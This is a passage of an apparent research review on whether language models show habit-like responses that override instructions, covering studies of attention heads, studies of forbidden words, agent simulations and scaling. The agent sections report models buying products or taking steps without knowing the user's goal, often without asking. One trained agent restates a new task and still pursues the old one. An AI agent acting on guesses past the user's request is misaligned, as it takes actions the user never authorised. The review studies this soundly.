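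GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights, answered with the true fact in just 4% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B did so in 30%. In GPT-2, two heads supplied almost 70% of the attention heads' total opposition to the false answer. They attended mainly to the false answer, "Google", and lowered its logit, rather than drawing "Apple" from the word "iPhone" as might have been expected.

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention to the false answer by five, which raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. Changing three heads in Pythia-6.9B also brought the share to 50%. Each model computes up to hundreds of thousands of attention values for a prompt, and these changes affected only a handful of them.

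Strengthening these heads seems to increase factual answers by suppressing copying, whether or not the copied word is true, rather than by improving factual recall. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the false statement in each prompt with the true one. If the heads suppressed only false information, strengthening them should then have done no harm, but it made both models give the correct answer less often. In GPT-2, accuracy fell below 90% when the researchers multiplied the attention by five and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at the higher setting, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

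Many of the original prompts also contained a hint. A model asked who made the Apple A5 chip, for example, can find "Apple" in the question. In the GPT-2 test set, 62% of the prompts had the correct answer in their subject. With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the fact in 71% of these cases but in only 23% of the others. In 45% of the cases without a hint, it gave neither answer. Pythia-6.9B recalled the fact without a hint about 30% of the time, and strengthening the heads raised this only to about 40%.

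Changing random heads did not have the same effect, so Campregher and colleagues agree that the original heads matter, but they disagree with the earlier account of what those heads do. Suppressing a copied word can make a memorized answer that already ranked second the top choice, without strengthening the model's recall of it.

All these experiments used models that are small by current standards, and none had been post-trained to follow instructions. The conflict was between a stored fact and a statement in the prompt. An instruction to end a proverb with "heavy" is unusual but contradicts no fact, so following it may involve other parts of the network.

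### A single false statement in newer models

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that recent models mostly do not hold on to facts they have learned well when the prompt contradicts them, which suggests that stored answers do not generally resist the prompt. The study sorted 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, by how many people view the Wikipedia page of their subject, because a model has probably seen facts about widely viewed subjects often in training.

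In one condition, the prompt contained a false answer as a plain statement, followed by the question. In another, the model first answered without help, and then, in the same conversation, the user said that a new source disagreed, gave the false statement and asked again. A third condition, run on 100 of the questions, included an instruction to use the model's own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. "Obscure" and "famous" are the least and most viewed thirds of the questions.

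| Model | Statement alone, obscure | Statement alone, famous | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
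| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

Except for Llama, the models followed a single statement nearly every time, even on famous subjects. Often there was no correct answer in memory for the statement to conflict with, since the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly when given no statement. But this can hardly explain why Claude and GPT-5.5 followed 98.7% of the false statements about famous subjects.

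Stored knowledge mattered more after a model had given its own answer. All the models except Gemini then resisted the new statement much more often on questions about famous facts than on questions about obscure ones. Jeripity Venkata argues that a prior answer brings the stored fact into direct competition with the new statement. But unlike the single statement, the conversation also included an explicit disagreement, and the model could repeat its earlier answer from the text. Repetition alone would not explain the difference between famous and obscure facts, but the comparison still does not separate the effect of stored knowledge from that of the conversation.

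Changing the instruction had the largest effect. All five models gave the false answer every time when the prompt told them to answer only from the document. When it told them to use their own knowledge, three of the models gave the false answer in about 12% of cases or fewer, although the document still contained the false statement. DeepSeek and Llama followed this instruction much less often. The warning about errors also gave the models a reason to distrust the document, so they may not have changed their answers only because they were told to.

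These results contradict the general claim that strong memories override prompts, but they are less of a problem for the narrower claim that some practised responses do. A model may treat a statement about a film's director as new information and accept it, as a person might. A request for a different ending to a proverb, however, gives no new information about how the proverb normally ends.

### A dial for choosing the source

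In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for what an instruction such as "use your own knowledge" changes inside the network. Their prompts contained a false statement, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely only on it. After fine-tuning on this task, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters reached 85% to 95% accuracy.

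The researchers then compared runs that differed only in the instruction. In one layer of each model, they found a single direction in the internal values that affected which source the model used. Moving a model's state along this direction switched its answer between the one in the prompt and the one from memory. The direction also worked in versions of the models without the fine-tuning, and for prompts that did not say which source to use.

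The two instructions also produced clearly different values along this direction in models that did the task well, but not in models that did it poorly. Minder and colleagues therefore have evidence that models use this direction on their own, as well as evidence that researchers can adjust the value along it. Their result suggests that the network can compute both answers and select between them at a common point. It does not show whether the same direction is involved when a model recites a proverb, because the task always offered a choice between two sources of fact.

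### Naming the forbidden word

An instruction that forbids a response can also make it more likely by mentioning it. People who try not to think of a white bear often find the thought harder to avoid, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for a similar effect in nine open models. They wrote 5,000 prompts that named a topic, told the model not to mention a particular word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They then measured the probability of the forbidden word.

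The word was usually more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of other text. The rebound was generally strongest with text related to the topic and weakest with repetitive text. The main exception was GPT-OSS-20B, which showed hardly any rebound.

This comparison does not show that the instruction made the word more likely than it would have been with no instruction. The baseline was the same instruction at a greater distance, and any word may be more likely soon after it has appeared. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that models give higher logits to tokens that have already occurred in the prompt, even random ones, an effect called contextual entrainment. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same for whole sentences, including false ones, across 26 models. The effect was weaker in larger models,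 and turning off 2% to 4% of the attention heads reduced it. The rebound could therefore come mainly from naming the word rather than from the "not".

Mann and colleagues also disabled the heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. About 27% of them had been raising the probability of the forbidden word and 30% had been lowering it, while the rest made little difference. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound.

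Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, made the more useful comparison by giving the model the same question with and without the prohibition. Each of the 2,500 prompts called for one word, and 500 were idioms missing their last word, such as "Spill the" for "beans". These idioms make the experiment the closest of the internal studies to the altered proverbs, although Rana asked the model to avoid the familiar ending and did not supply another. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is post-trained.

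The model broke the rule more often when the forbidden word was more likely without the rule. The word appeared in 5% of answers when that probability was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher, though individual prompts varied widely around this trend. Prior strength had a similar influence on Wang's margins, but here it changed the answers the model wrote.

Naming the forbidden word sometimes backfired by raising its probability. This happened in 27% of the prompts where the model broke the rule and 13% of those where it obeyed, or about one prompt in six overall. The model rarely broke the rule when the word was unlikely to begin with, but when it did, the prohibition had typically raised the word's probability. In most failures, the prohibition lowered the probability too little or hardly changed it.

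When the model was about to answer, its attention heads attended to "Do not" and to the forbidden word about as much in failures as in successes, so the failures did not come from paying less attention to the instruction. But attention does not show how the model uses the information. Failures and successes differed in the last six of the network's 28 layers, where the feed-forward layers raised the logit of the forbidden word and attention mostly lowered it. The figures below are for the final layer, on prompts where the word had a probability of at least 0.8 without the prohibition.

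| | Feed-forward contribution | Attention contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeyed | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Model used the forbidden word | +12.4 | −0.8 |

Without the prohibition, the two groups of prompts had almost identical contributions, so the difference depends on how the network responds to the instruction.

Rana confirmed the role of the late layers by activation patching, replacing their activations with values from the run without the prohibition. In prompts where the model had obeyed, this raised the probability of the forbidden word by up to 0.38. In prompts where it had failed, the patch lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so removing the instruction's effect seemed to help. However, Rana deliberately included many failures on words with low initial probability, where naming the word often makes it more likely, so the second result does not describe the usual failure.

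### Are there separate pathways?

If a network were divided like the two-pathway model of the Stroop task, one set of components would produce practised responses and another would carry out instructions. Rana's feed-forward layers and attention heads come closest to this division, since they push in opposite directions. But the feed-forward layers responded to the instruction too. When the model obeyed, they pushed less towards the forbidden word, and this change was larger than the change in attention. Replacing the attention output of any single layer changed the word's probability by at most 0.10.

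Individual heads do not have fixed roles either. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) disabled heads in Gemma-2B to see whether each one favoured memory or the prompt. When the prompt contained a single false sentence, removing any of the four most influential heads made the false answer more likely, as expected of memory heads. When a whole passage supported the false answer, removing two of those four heads made that answer less likely. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that favoured the false statement when the answer was a place but the fact when the answer was a language.

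Combining changes that work separately can also fail. Li and colleagues tried to restore the memorized answer in prompts with a supporting passage, where its probability was 0.03. Changing the best component raised it to 0.12 and changing the best three raised it to 0.24, but changing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. If memory and context had separate pathways, weakening more of the context pathway should not have made the memorized answer less likely. Li and colleagues conclude that the same heads carry both kinds of information and that a head's effect depends on what earlier layers pass to it.

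The evidence therefore supports competition between answers, but it does not show that the network has one part for habits and another for instructions. "Memory head" describes what a head does in a certain kind of prompt. Separate pathways might still exist for phrases that appear very often in training, which these studies hardly examined, or in larger models whose internals outside researchers cannot inspect.

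A memory pathway might not be a habit pathway, even if it were clearly separate. A model that answers "Warsaw" to someone who wants the true capital of Poland is using its memory for a purpose, and a goal-directed rat also relies on what it learned about the lever. Silencing such a pathway could help test for habit only if the experiment also changed whether the outcome was worth having.

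## Whether the response persists when the goal changes

To test whether a rat presses a lever out of habit, an experimenter can spoil the food it earns and see whether it keeps pressing. To run the same test on a language model, the experimenter first has to decide what goal the model's actions serve.

### What counts as an outcome

The closest counterpart to the food is the reward in reinforcement learning, a score that the training software computes from the model's actions and uses to adjust its weights. If putting phones in drawers earns a high score, the model will put phones in drawers more often. But the score exists only during training, so nobody can devalue it afterwards. Lowering the score and resuming training would not work as a test, because that would penalize the action directly. Psychologists withhold food during the test to avoid the same problem.

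A user's stated goal is easier to change. Someone who wanted two phones in a drawer can ask for them in the safe instead, without any change to the model's weights. A user can also offer points for each correct answer in the prompt and later say the points are worthless. In both cases the change reaches the model as text, so a model that fails to take in the new text will look just like one that is insensitive to the outcome.

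A model that has only been pretrained may have no outcome to devalue. The next word in a training text is the same whatever the model predicts, so its predictions don't produce outcomes the way a lever press produces food. Such a model may still respond to payoffs described in a prompt. Schulz and Scheuber cite a text-based choice task in which GPT-3 showed signs of planning from knowledge of which actions lead to which outcomes. An experimenter could devalue one of those payoffs, but this would test behaviour that the prompt had set up, not a response that the model had learned in pretraining.

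### Acting on a task of "xxxx"

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to devaluation so far. It uses three simulations in which an agent reads descriptions and types actions. In ALFWorld the agent moves, heats and cleans household objects, in ScienceWorld it carries out science experiments, and in WebShop it buys products that have to match a request.

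The experiment used 400 situations from the middle of real runs, with every copy of the task replaced by "xxxx". The earlier actions, the latest observation and the available actions stayed in the prompt. Five models each responded ten times to every situation, and could either act or ask the user a question.

GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. The rates for the other four models ranged from 41.9% to 99.2%. The ScienceWorld rate may be low partly because asking was easy there. ScienceWorld has a built-in command that displays the task, and nearly all the requests there used it.

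Liu and colleagues then compared situations that suggested a next step with situations that left the choice open. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe will probably open the safe, while one that has only picked up the phone still has to choose where to go. The table shows how often each model acted, first for suggested steps and then for open choices.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
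|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% / 28.9% | 60.2% / 1.8% | 100% / 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.7% / 14.3% | 58.4% / 13.9% | 99.8% / 92.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.3% / 58.3% | 95.8% / 87.5% | 98.0% / 87.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.3% / 76.9% | 97.2% / 87.5% | 99.2% / 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% / 95.4% | 95.8% / 92.1% | 96.4% / 87.8% |

A suggested step has a very large effect on GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek in the first two simulations. This result deserves some caution because the grouping was exploratory and later adjusted by hand. Liu and colleagues fixed the WebShop groups before running the models, but most models acted so often there that a cue could hardly raise the rate.

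The earlier actions in these prompts are evidence about the task, because they came from runs in which the agent could read it. An action that looks like a habit triggered by a cue may therefore be an inference from that evidence. If an agent has carried a phone to a safe, the user probably wants the phone in the safe, and opening the door does no harm if the guess is wrong. Buying a product is riskier. On a page selling curtains, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the goal was missing, but reasoned that grey must have been required because it had just selected it ("otherwise why click it?"). It then bought the curtains. The inference was sensible, but asking first would have done no harm.

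DeepSeek also acknowledged the missing requirements in 920 of its 960 WebShop actions, but in all of those 920 it still took an action whose suitability depended on the missing details. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged missing requirements in fewer than 3% of its actions in each simulation. This low rate is weak evidence that it didn't notice them, because the analysis it returned was typically only about 100 characters long.

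Another of their experiments shows that whether it is reasonable to act without asking depends on what information is missing. They ran whole episodes with damaged task descriptions and let the agents ask about them. In ALFWorld, "put a kettle in the shelf" might become "kettle shelf". GPT-5.6-Sol never asked, and its success rate fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%. In ScienceWorld, the damaged text might no longer specify which result belonged to which coloured box. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%, and it had asked nothing in 59 of the 62 episodes it failed because of the damage. Across all five models, the agents asked nothing in 82% of such episodes.

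These experiments show that an agent can act with little or no information about the goal. Because "xxxx" does not make any outcome worthless, they do not show that the agent would keep pursuing a goal the user had dropped.

### Replacing the task

For a closer test, Liu and colleagues gave the agent a different task partway through. They left the rest of the prompt alone and chose new tasks for which the next action in the original run would be wrong. If that action was to select blue on a product page, for example, the new task might call for red. They replayed each case in the simulator to check that the new task was still achievable. Their measure is the share of responses that stick to the old action:

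source-action persistence = responses that repeat the recorded action / all responses

They measured persistence on 458 cases, with five responses to each, while fine-tuning seven open models on recorded runs that included complete task descriptions. Training lasted 800 updates of eight examples each, so a model saw each example a little more than four times. The table gives persistence before and after training.

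| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4% → 21.1% | 0.5% → 10.2% | 10.0% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% → 14.3% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 12.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.1% → 15.3% | 0.5% → 7.8% | 6.2% → 7.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% → 18.9% | 1.0% → 9.1% | 6.3% → 14.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2% → 37.9% | 0.2% → 13.3% | 2.3% → 17.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
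| Ministral-8B | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |

Persistence rose in 20 of the 21 comparisons. It still stayed below half in all but one, so the agents usually did not repeat the old action.

Part of the rise in persistence may occur because an untrained model often breaks the required format or rarely chooses the recorded action under any task, which gives it a low score even if it isn't sensitive to the task. Starting the comparison after 20 updates, when a model has had some practice with the format, reduces this problem. From that point, persistence in Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld still rose from 11.1% to 42.9%, and 20 of the 21 comparisons again showed an increase.

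Liu and colleagues suggest that training allows a shortcut. When a recorded run ends with a purchase, a model can predict the purchase either by comparing the product with the request or from the fact that the agent has just finished selecting options. Both methods give the right prediction on the training data, so the model doesn't have to learn to make the comparison. Consistent with this, attention to the words of the task fell during fine-tuning, while attention to the current observation rose. But later tokens can also carry information about the task, so a model may still use that information indirectly.

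Reinforcement learning is more like the rat's training than fine-tuning on recorded runs is, because the model learns from the results of its own actions instead of by imitation. Liu and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B. After 200 updates, persistence had risen from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld, from 0.5% to 2.6% in ScienceWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop. The WebShop result is notable because imitation had not raised persistence there for the same model.

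To test whether the agents had lost track of the task, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on GPT-5.4 demonstrations that restated the task at the start of each step. Persistence still grew between update 20 and update 800 in all three simulations. In one ALFWorld case, the agent was holding a phone at a drawer, and its new task was to put two phones in the safe. It restated the task correctly, then put the phone in the drawer. Seven actions would have completed the new task from there.

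After long training, the agent took an action that fitted the situation and the old task, even though it had just written down the goal that made the action pointless. This is a single case, but earlier evidence showed these features only separately.

### How close this comes to devaluation

A new task changes the desired outcome without forbidding any action. The request for phones in the safe does not mention the drawer, so the agent has to work out that the drawer no longer serves the goal. De Wit's coin experiment posed the same kind of problem. The agent also acts without feedback, as rats do in the devaluation test.

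The experiment has no comparison case in which the original outcome is still valued. Adams and Dickinson needed two foods to show that their rats stopped pressing because the food they had earned by pressing had lost its value. For an agent, the equivalent comparison is how often it takes the recorded action when the original task is still in place. If training raises that rate from 20% to 90%, and persistence under the new task from 1% to 15%, the gap widens from 19 to 75 percentage points. By that measure, the agent has become more sensitive to its goal even though persistence has risen.

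The agent's prompt also shows its earlier actions, fetching a phone and walking to a drawer, whereas a rat in the test box has no written record of its last session. Some of the persistence could therefore come from continuing a pattern in the text. The prompts stayed the same throughout training, so the rise in persistence must come from changes in the weights, but training may have strengthened a general tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the history.

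Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, made an action useless in a different way. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through a grid towards a goal. In one version, it needed a key to open a door on the way, and it collected the key every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted steps led towards the key.

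The agent could see the whole grid and that it had no door, so it was still somewhat drawn to a key it could no longer use. But nobody had trained this agent to collect keys in these grids. The attraction presumably comes from text in which keys are worth having, or from the prompt, which explains what keys and doors do. It also did little harm, since the agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs.

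### Telling a model that its answer does not matter

Researchers can also change what an action is worth by telling the model in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had to measure blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them. In some runs they used the system prompt to encourage the model to "really go for it", and in others to tell it that the answer did not matter, "so why bother".

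Encouragement improved the towers and discouragement made them worse, especially when there were five blocks to choose from. Even with encouragement, the model fell far short of what its separately measured abilities allowed. Its effort therefore depended somewhat on the stated value of the answer, whereas a purely cue-driven response would not. But text in which someone is told not to bother may also tend to continue with careless work, and a model could reproduce that pattern without representing the value of anything.

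Promises of money and threats are both weak tests for habit because their results are ambiguous. If a tip fails to raise a model's accuracy, the model may be insensitive to the payoff, or it may already be performing as well as it can. If accuracy does rise, the prompt may simply have drawn more attention to the task. Tips and threats are also meant to change motivation in general, whereas a test for habit should devalue one particular outcome. A better test would attach different payoffs to two actions, cancel one payoff, and check whether only the matching action became less frequent.

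Persistence can even be a sign of goal-directed action. In another of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a tower of blocks collapses while the agent is building it, and the agent can start again or give up. They count rebuilding as goal-directed because the tower is still the goal.

### A devaluation experiment for an agent

Schulz and Scheuber's proposal includes the comparisons that the existing experiments lack. They are interested in compulsive behaviour and start from a study of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy participants did, but knew less about which response earned which outcome. When some outcomes became worthless, the patients kept responding for them more often than healthy participants did.

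As in other devaluation tests on people, this could mean either excess habit or weak goal-directed control. De Wit and colleagues reported that overtraining failed to induce habits in their experiments, which is some evidence for weak control.

A machine version would proceed as follows.

1. Make identical copies of a language-model agent and train them to respond to cues for rewards. One copy trains briefly and the other at length.
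2. Make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent.
3. Test the agents without feedback, so that the test teaches them nothing.
4. Test whether they know which response earns which outcome.
5. Silence the part of the network that links the cue directly to the response, and test again.

If an agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the theories predict different results.

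| | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent keeps responding | After brief and extended training alike | Only after extended training |
| Knowledge of which response earns what | Impaired | Intact |
| Effect of silencing the link from cue to response | The agent still keeps responding | The agent stops responding for the worthless outcome |

Language models need one more control, because the text they learned from includes descriptions of habit experiments. A model might keep responding after long training because that is what happens in those descriptions. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a "told copy", which is the same model without the experimental training but with a description of that training in its prompt. If the told copy behaves like the trained one, the description alone was enough to produce the behavior. The experimenters must first check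 on a separate task that the told copy can use such a description, since a small model may not be able to.

They would also ask models from other developers to predict the results. They tried this on a published study in which GPT-4 had given more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and calmer ones after a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes, so the study's results could reflect either an anxiety-like state or a plausible continuation of the text. Other models might likewise predict that overtraining produces habits. The silencing step therefore matters most, because it changes the network but not the text.

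Silencing is also the hardest step, because it requires a model whose habit and goal-directed components can be told apart. The experiments on attention heads found no such clean division, and Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current networks rarely allow silencing. Without it, the argument would rest entirely on the behavioural tests, and only results that other models had failed to predict would count as evidence.

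If the agent can still make the old response during the phase that sets the reward to zero, it will learn directly that the response no longer earns the reward. The agent should encounter the worthless outcome separately, as rats do when they receive the food away from the lever. The knowledge test is also hard to interpret. An agent might correctly state which response produces which outcome and still fail to use this knowledge when it acts, like the agent that restated the task about the safe. Its correct statement would then suggest excess habit when the agent had actually failed to apply what it knew.

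In November 2026 Schulz and Scheuber described this as a design that nobody had yet run. A related experiment shows that the first step is practical. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical small language models. Both models in a pair received the same rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on its answers. That model later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. The experiment tested learning speed and did not devalue an outcome, but it shows that the consequences of a model's own answers can have a lasting effect on it.

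### A simulated agent that keeps pressing

Overtraining has produced habit-like persistence in a much simpler artificial agent. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) built an agent from two small neural networks that receive the same information. The control network chooses the actions, and the default network learns to predict them, under a penalty on its own complexity. The control network receives reward, but also a penalty whenever its choices differ from the default network's predictions.

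In their version of the lever experiment, pressing earned 1 point half the time and resting always earned 0.1. The agent practised for between 100 and 2,000 trials. Then pressing stopped earning points, and the agent had 750 more trials to adjust. The longer it had practised, the more often it still pressed the lever at the end.

The cost of departing from the default explains why. If the default stays fixed and the control network has found the best balance between reward and cost, its preference is

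log odds of pressing = log odds under the default + (average reward for pressing − average reward for resting) / c

where c is the weight on the cost, which was 0.1 in the simulation. Suppose that pressing now pays nothing and resting pays 0.1. The reward term is then (0 − 0.1) / 0.1 = −1. An agent whose default is evenly split will press 27% of the time. If long practice has moved the default to 95% pressing, the log odds are 2.9 − 1 = 1.9, and the agent will press 87% of the time for no reward. The formula works like the margin in earlier sections, with the default in the place of the learned prior and the reward in the place of the instruction.

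These figures only illustrate the mechanism, since the real default network also keeps learning and gradually drifts away from pressing. A larger reward for resting can also overcome the tendency to press. In another version of the simulation, resting gave an average reward of 0.6 after the change. The reward term is then −6, and the same practised agent would end up pressing less than 5% of the time.

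Removing the default network weakened the effect of long practice. Schulz and Scheuber hope to get the same kind of evidence by silencing a pathway. In a navigation task, Moskovitz and colleagues removed the control network instead. The agent had travelled to one goal in 90% of its training runs and to another in 10%. With only its default network left, it always went to the more common goal, even when the signal was for the other one.

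The lever simulation does not test outcome devaluation, however, because points keep their value throughout and only their connection with the lever changes. The agent also keeps learning from the missing rewards, so the simulation measures how slowly it learns something new. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a comparable experiment on language models, which would test whether more training with human feedback makes behaviour more resistant to later training that rewards only finishing the task. Like the simulation, this experiment would measure resistance to new learning.

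The simulation shows that a habit-like mechanism can make an overtrained agent keep responding the same way after the goal changes, but it cannot show that language models contain such a mechanism. Moskovitz and colleagues gave their agent two networks from the start and penalized only one of them for complexity, whereas nobody builds a separate default network into a language model.

### Habits that need no outcome

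The default network learns from what the agent does, whether or not the action is rewarded. *Habits without values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) proposes a similar theory, in which taking an action directly strengthens the habit, whatever the outcome. Reward matters only indirectly, because people and animals tend to repeat rewarded actions. Many computational models instead treat a habit as a stored estimate of how much reward an action will bring.

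Some evidence from people supports this. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often participants made a response separately from how much it was worth. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and these habits had little to do with value-based measures. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes a similar bias towards repeated actions that does not depend directly on past rewards, and distinguishes it from the associations usually found in devaluation studies.

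The theory fits pretraining surprisingly well. At each step of next-word training, the push on a token's score before the scores become probabilities is

push on a token = (1 if the token came next, otherwise 0) − the probability the model gave it

Pretraining makes a model more likely to predict "fonder" each time the word follows "Absence makes the heart grow", whether or not the text achieved anything. A habit similarly gets stronger each time someone repeats the action. Fine-tuning on recorded runs uses the same training rule, which may be why the agents that Liu and colleagues trained could learn actions without learning their purpose. The comparison with habit is imperfect because a model in pretraining learns from other people's writing, not from its own actions.

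If habits can form without outcomes, a pretrained model could have habits even though it has never received a reward. The devaluation test would then be hard to apply. An experimenter could give "fonder" an outcome, such as points awarded in a prompt, and later cancel the points. But a model that still wrote "fonder" might do so because the word correctly completes the proverb, with or without points.

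Psychologists also disagree about whether habits ignore outcomes. *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven* argues that habits respond to the value of a goal and the chance of reaching it, but more slowly, because people pay less attention to the consequences of routine behaviour. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* argues, with evidence from several fields, that habits work independently of goals. If habits are only slow to adjust, a brief test without feedback may end before a person has adjusted. A language model has no obvious equivalent of this delay. Its weights do not change during the test, so it can adjust only through the text in its context, including any reasoning it writes first.

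### Habit and its rivals

A model may give the old response because it cannot produce the right one. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure can reflect limited ability instead of a missing goal. With the complete task in the prompt, Qwen3-8B succeeded in none of its 150 WebShop episodes and Qwen3-32B in 0.7%, so the fact that they also kept shopping when the task was "xxxx" is weak evidence about their goals. Inability is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.6-Sol, which completed 94.7% of ALFWorld episodes when given the task.

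When a task is replaced, the agent may also fail because it has trouble doing the new one. After training on all three simulations together, Qwen3-8B repeated the old action in 11% of WebShop responses and took a verified first step towards the new goal in 78%. In ALFWorld, it repeated the old action in 7% of responses and took a verified first step in only 13%. Some of the remaining responses may have been other good moves, but the 13% figure suggests that the agent often had trouble with the new task itself, not just with abandoning the old one.

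Ambiguity is a good explanation for why the model acts on "xxxx", where it has to either guess or ask a question. It explains much less once the agent has a complete new task, especially one it has just restated. It also explains little of the proverb errors, because human checkers found those prompts clear.

The model may be drawing a reasonable conclusion about what the user meant, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out. It accounts well for the agent that opens a safe after carrying a phone to it. It is also somewhat plausible when the task has been replaced, because nothing in the prompt reveals the change. The history looks as though the agent had been pursuing the new task all along, and an agent might take its own position at the drawer as a sign that the drawer matters. Telling the agent that the user changed the goal after its last action would remove the basis for this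 inference. When Camassa and Shiller told models that the earlier replies were scripted, most improved but still often continued the pattern, so a mistaken inference from the history could explain only part of that failure.

Habit becomes the better explanation when an agent can do the new task, has been told that the old goal no longer applies, and still repeats the old action, more often after longer training. The example of the agent with the phone in its hand comes closest to meeting these conditions, but it is a single response from a model with 8 billion weights, and the agent had not been told of any change. No experiment with the proverbs, puzzles or trained conventions has made a previously valued outcome worthless, so the evidence can establish strong learned responses but not habits in the strict sense. A decisive experiment would need to tell trained agents about the change, have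 them choose between actions that lead to the old goal and the new one, and give them the same choice while the old goal still applies.

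## Effects of model size and training

The agent that put the phone in the drawer had 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and a larger model might not have made that mistake. Larger models make better use of the prompt, which helps them give the instructed answer, but they also learn familiar text more thoroughly, which makes the familiar answer harder to displace. On some tasks accuracy falls as models get larger, then partly recovers, while on others researchers have seen no recovery. Further training can also make a model more or less likely to follow instructions over learned patterns, depending on the training data.

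### Two quantities that grow together

Suppose a model gives each of two answers some support, measured on the same logarithmic scale as the margin. Most of the support for the familiar answer comes from the learned prior, and most of the support for the other answer comes from the instruction.

margin = support for the instructed answer − support for the familiar answer

The numbers in this example are invented. The last column shows how often each model would give the instructed answer if it chose between these two answers in proportion to their probabilities.

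| Model | Support for instructed answer | Support for familiar answer | Margin | Gives instructed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Medium | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Large | 6 | 4 | 2 | 88% |

Support for the proverb and support for the request both rise with each increase in model size. The medium model knows the proverb much better than the small one but is only slightly better at using the request, so it does worse. The large model has the strongest prior for the proverb but still does best. A researcher would therefore report inverse scaling after testing only the small and medium models, but steady progress after testing only the medium and large ones.

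The recovery is not guaranteed. If the instruction gave the instructed answer a support of 3 instead of 6 in the large model, the margin would be −1 and the model would give that answer 27% of the time. One reason to expect an eventual recovery is that the prior should level off. In next-word training, the updates that raise and lower a token's probability cancel out on average once that probability matches how often the token comes next. But "heavy" almost never follows "Absence makes the heart grow", so the prior may grow a lot before it levels off.

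The falling curves from the Inverse Scaling Prize show only the margin between the two quantities, not how either one changed. Wang's experiment with redefined words comes closer to showing this, because interference from the old meaning fell somewhat with model size after adjusting for the strength of the prior.

### Partial recovery in PaLM

Wei and colleagues ran the prize tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the original evaluations. With that version included, six of the eleven tasks showed U-shaped scaling, four still showed inverse scaling, and accuracy on the remaining one rose with size.

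McKenzie and colleagues attribute poor performance on three tasks to a strong prior. As model size increased, accuracy partly recovered on Resisting Correction and Memo Trap but fell with each increase on Redefine. It also did not recover on Pattern Match Suppression, in which the model must end a sequence unexpectedly. The smallest PaLM model got 4.8% of those items right, and no larger one got more than 0.1%.

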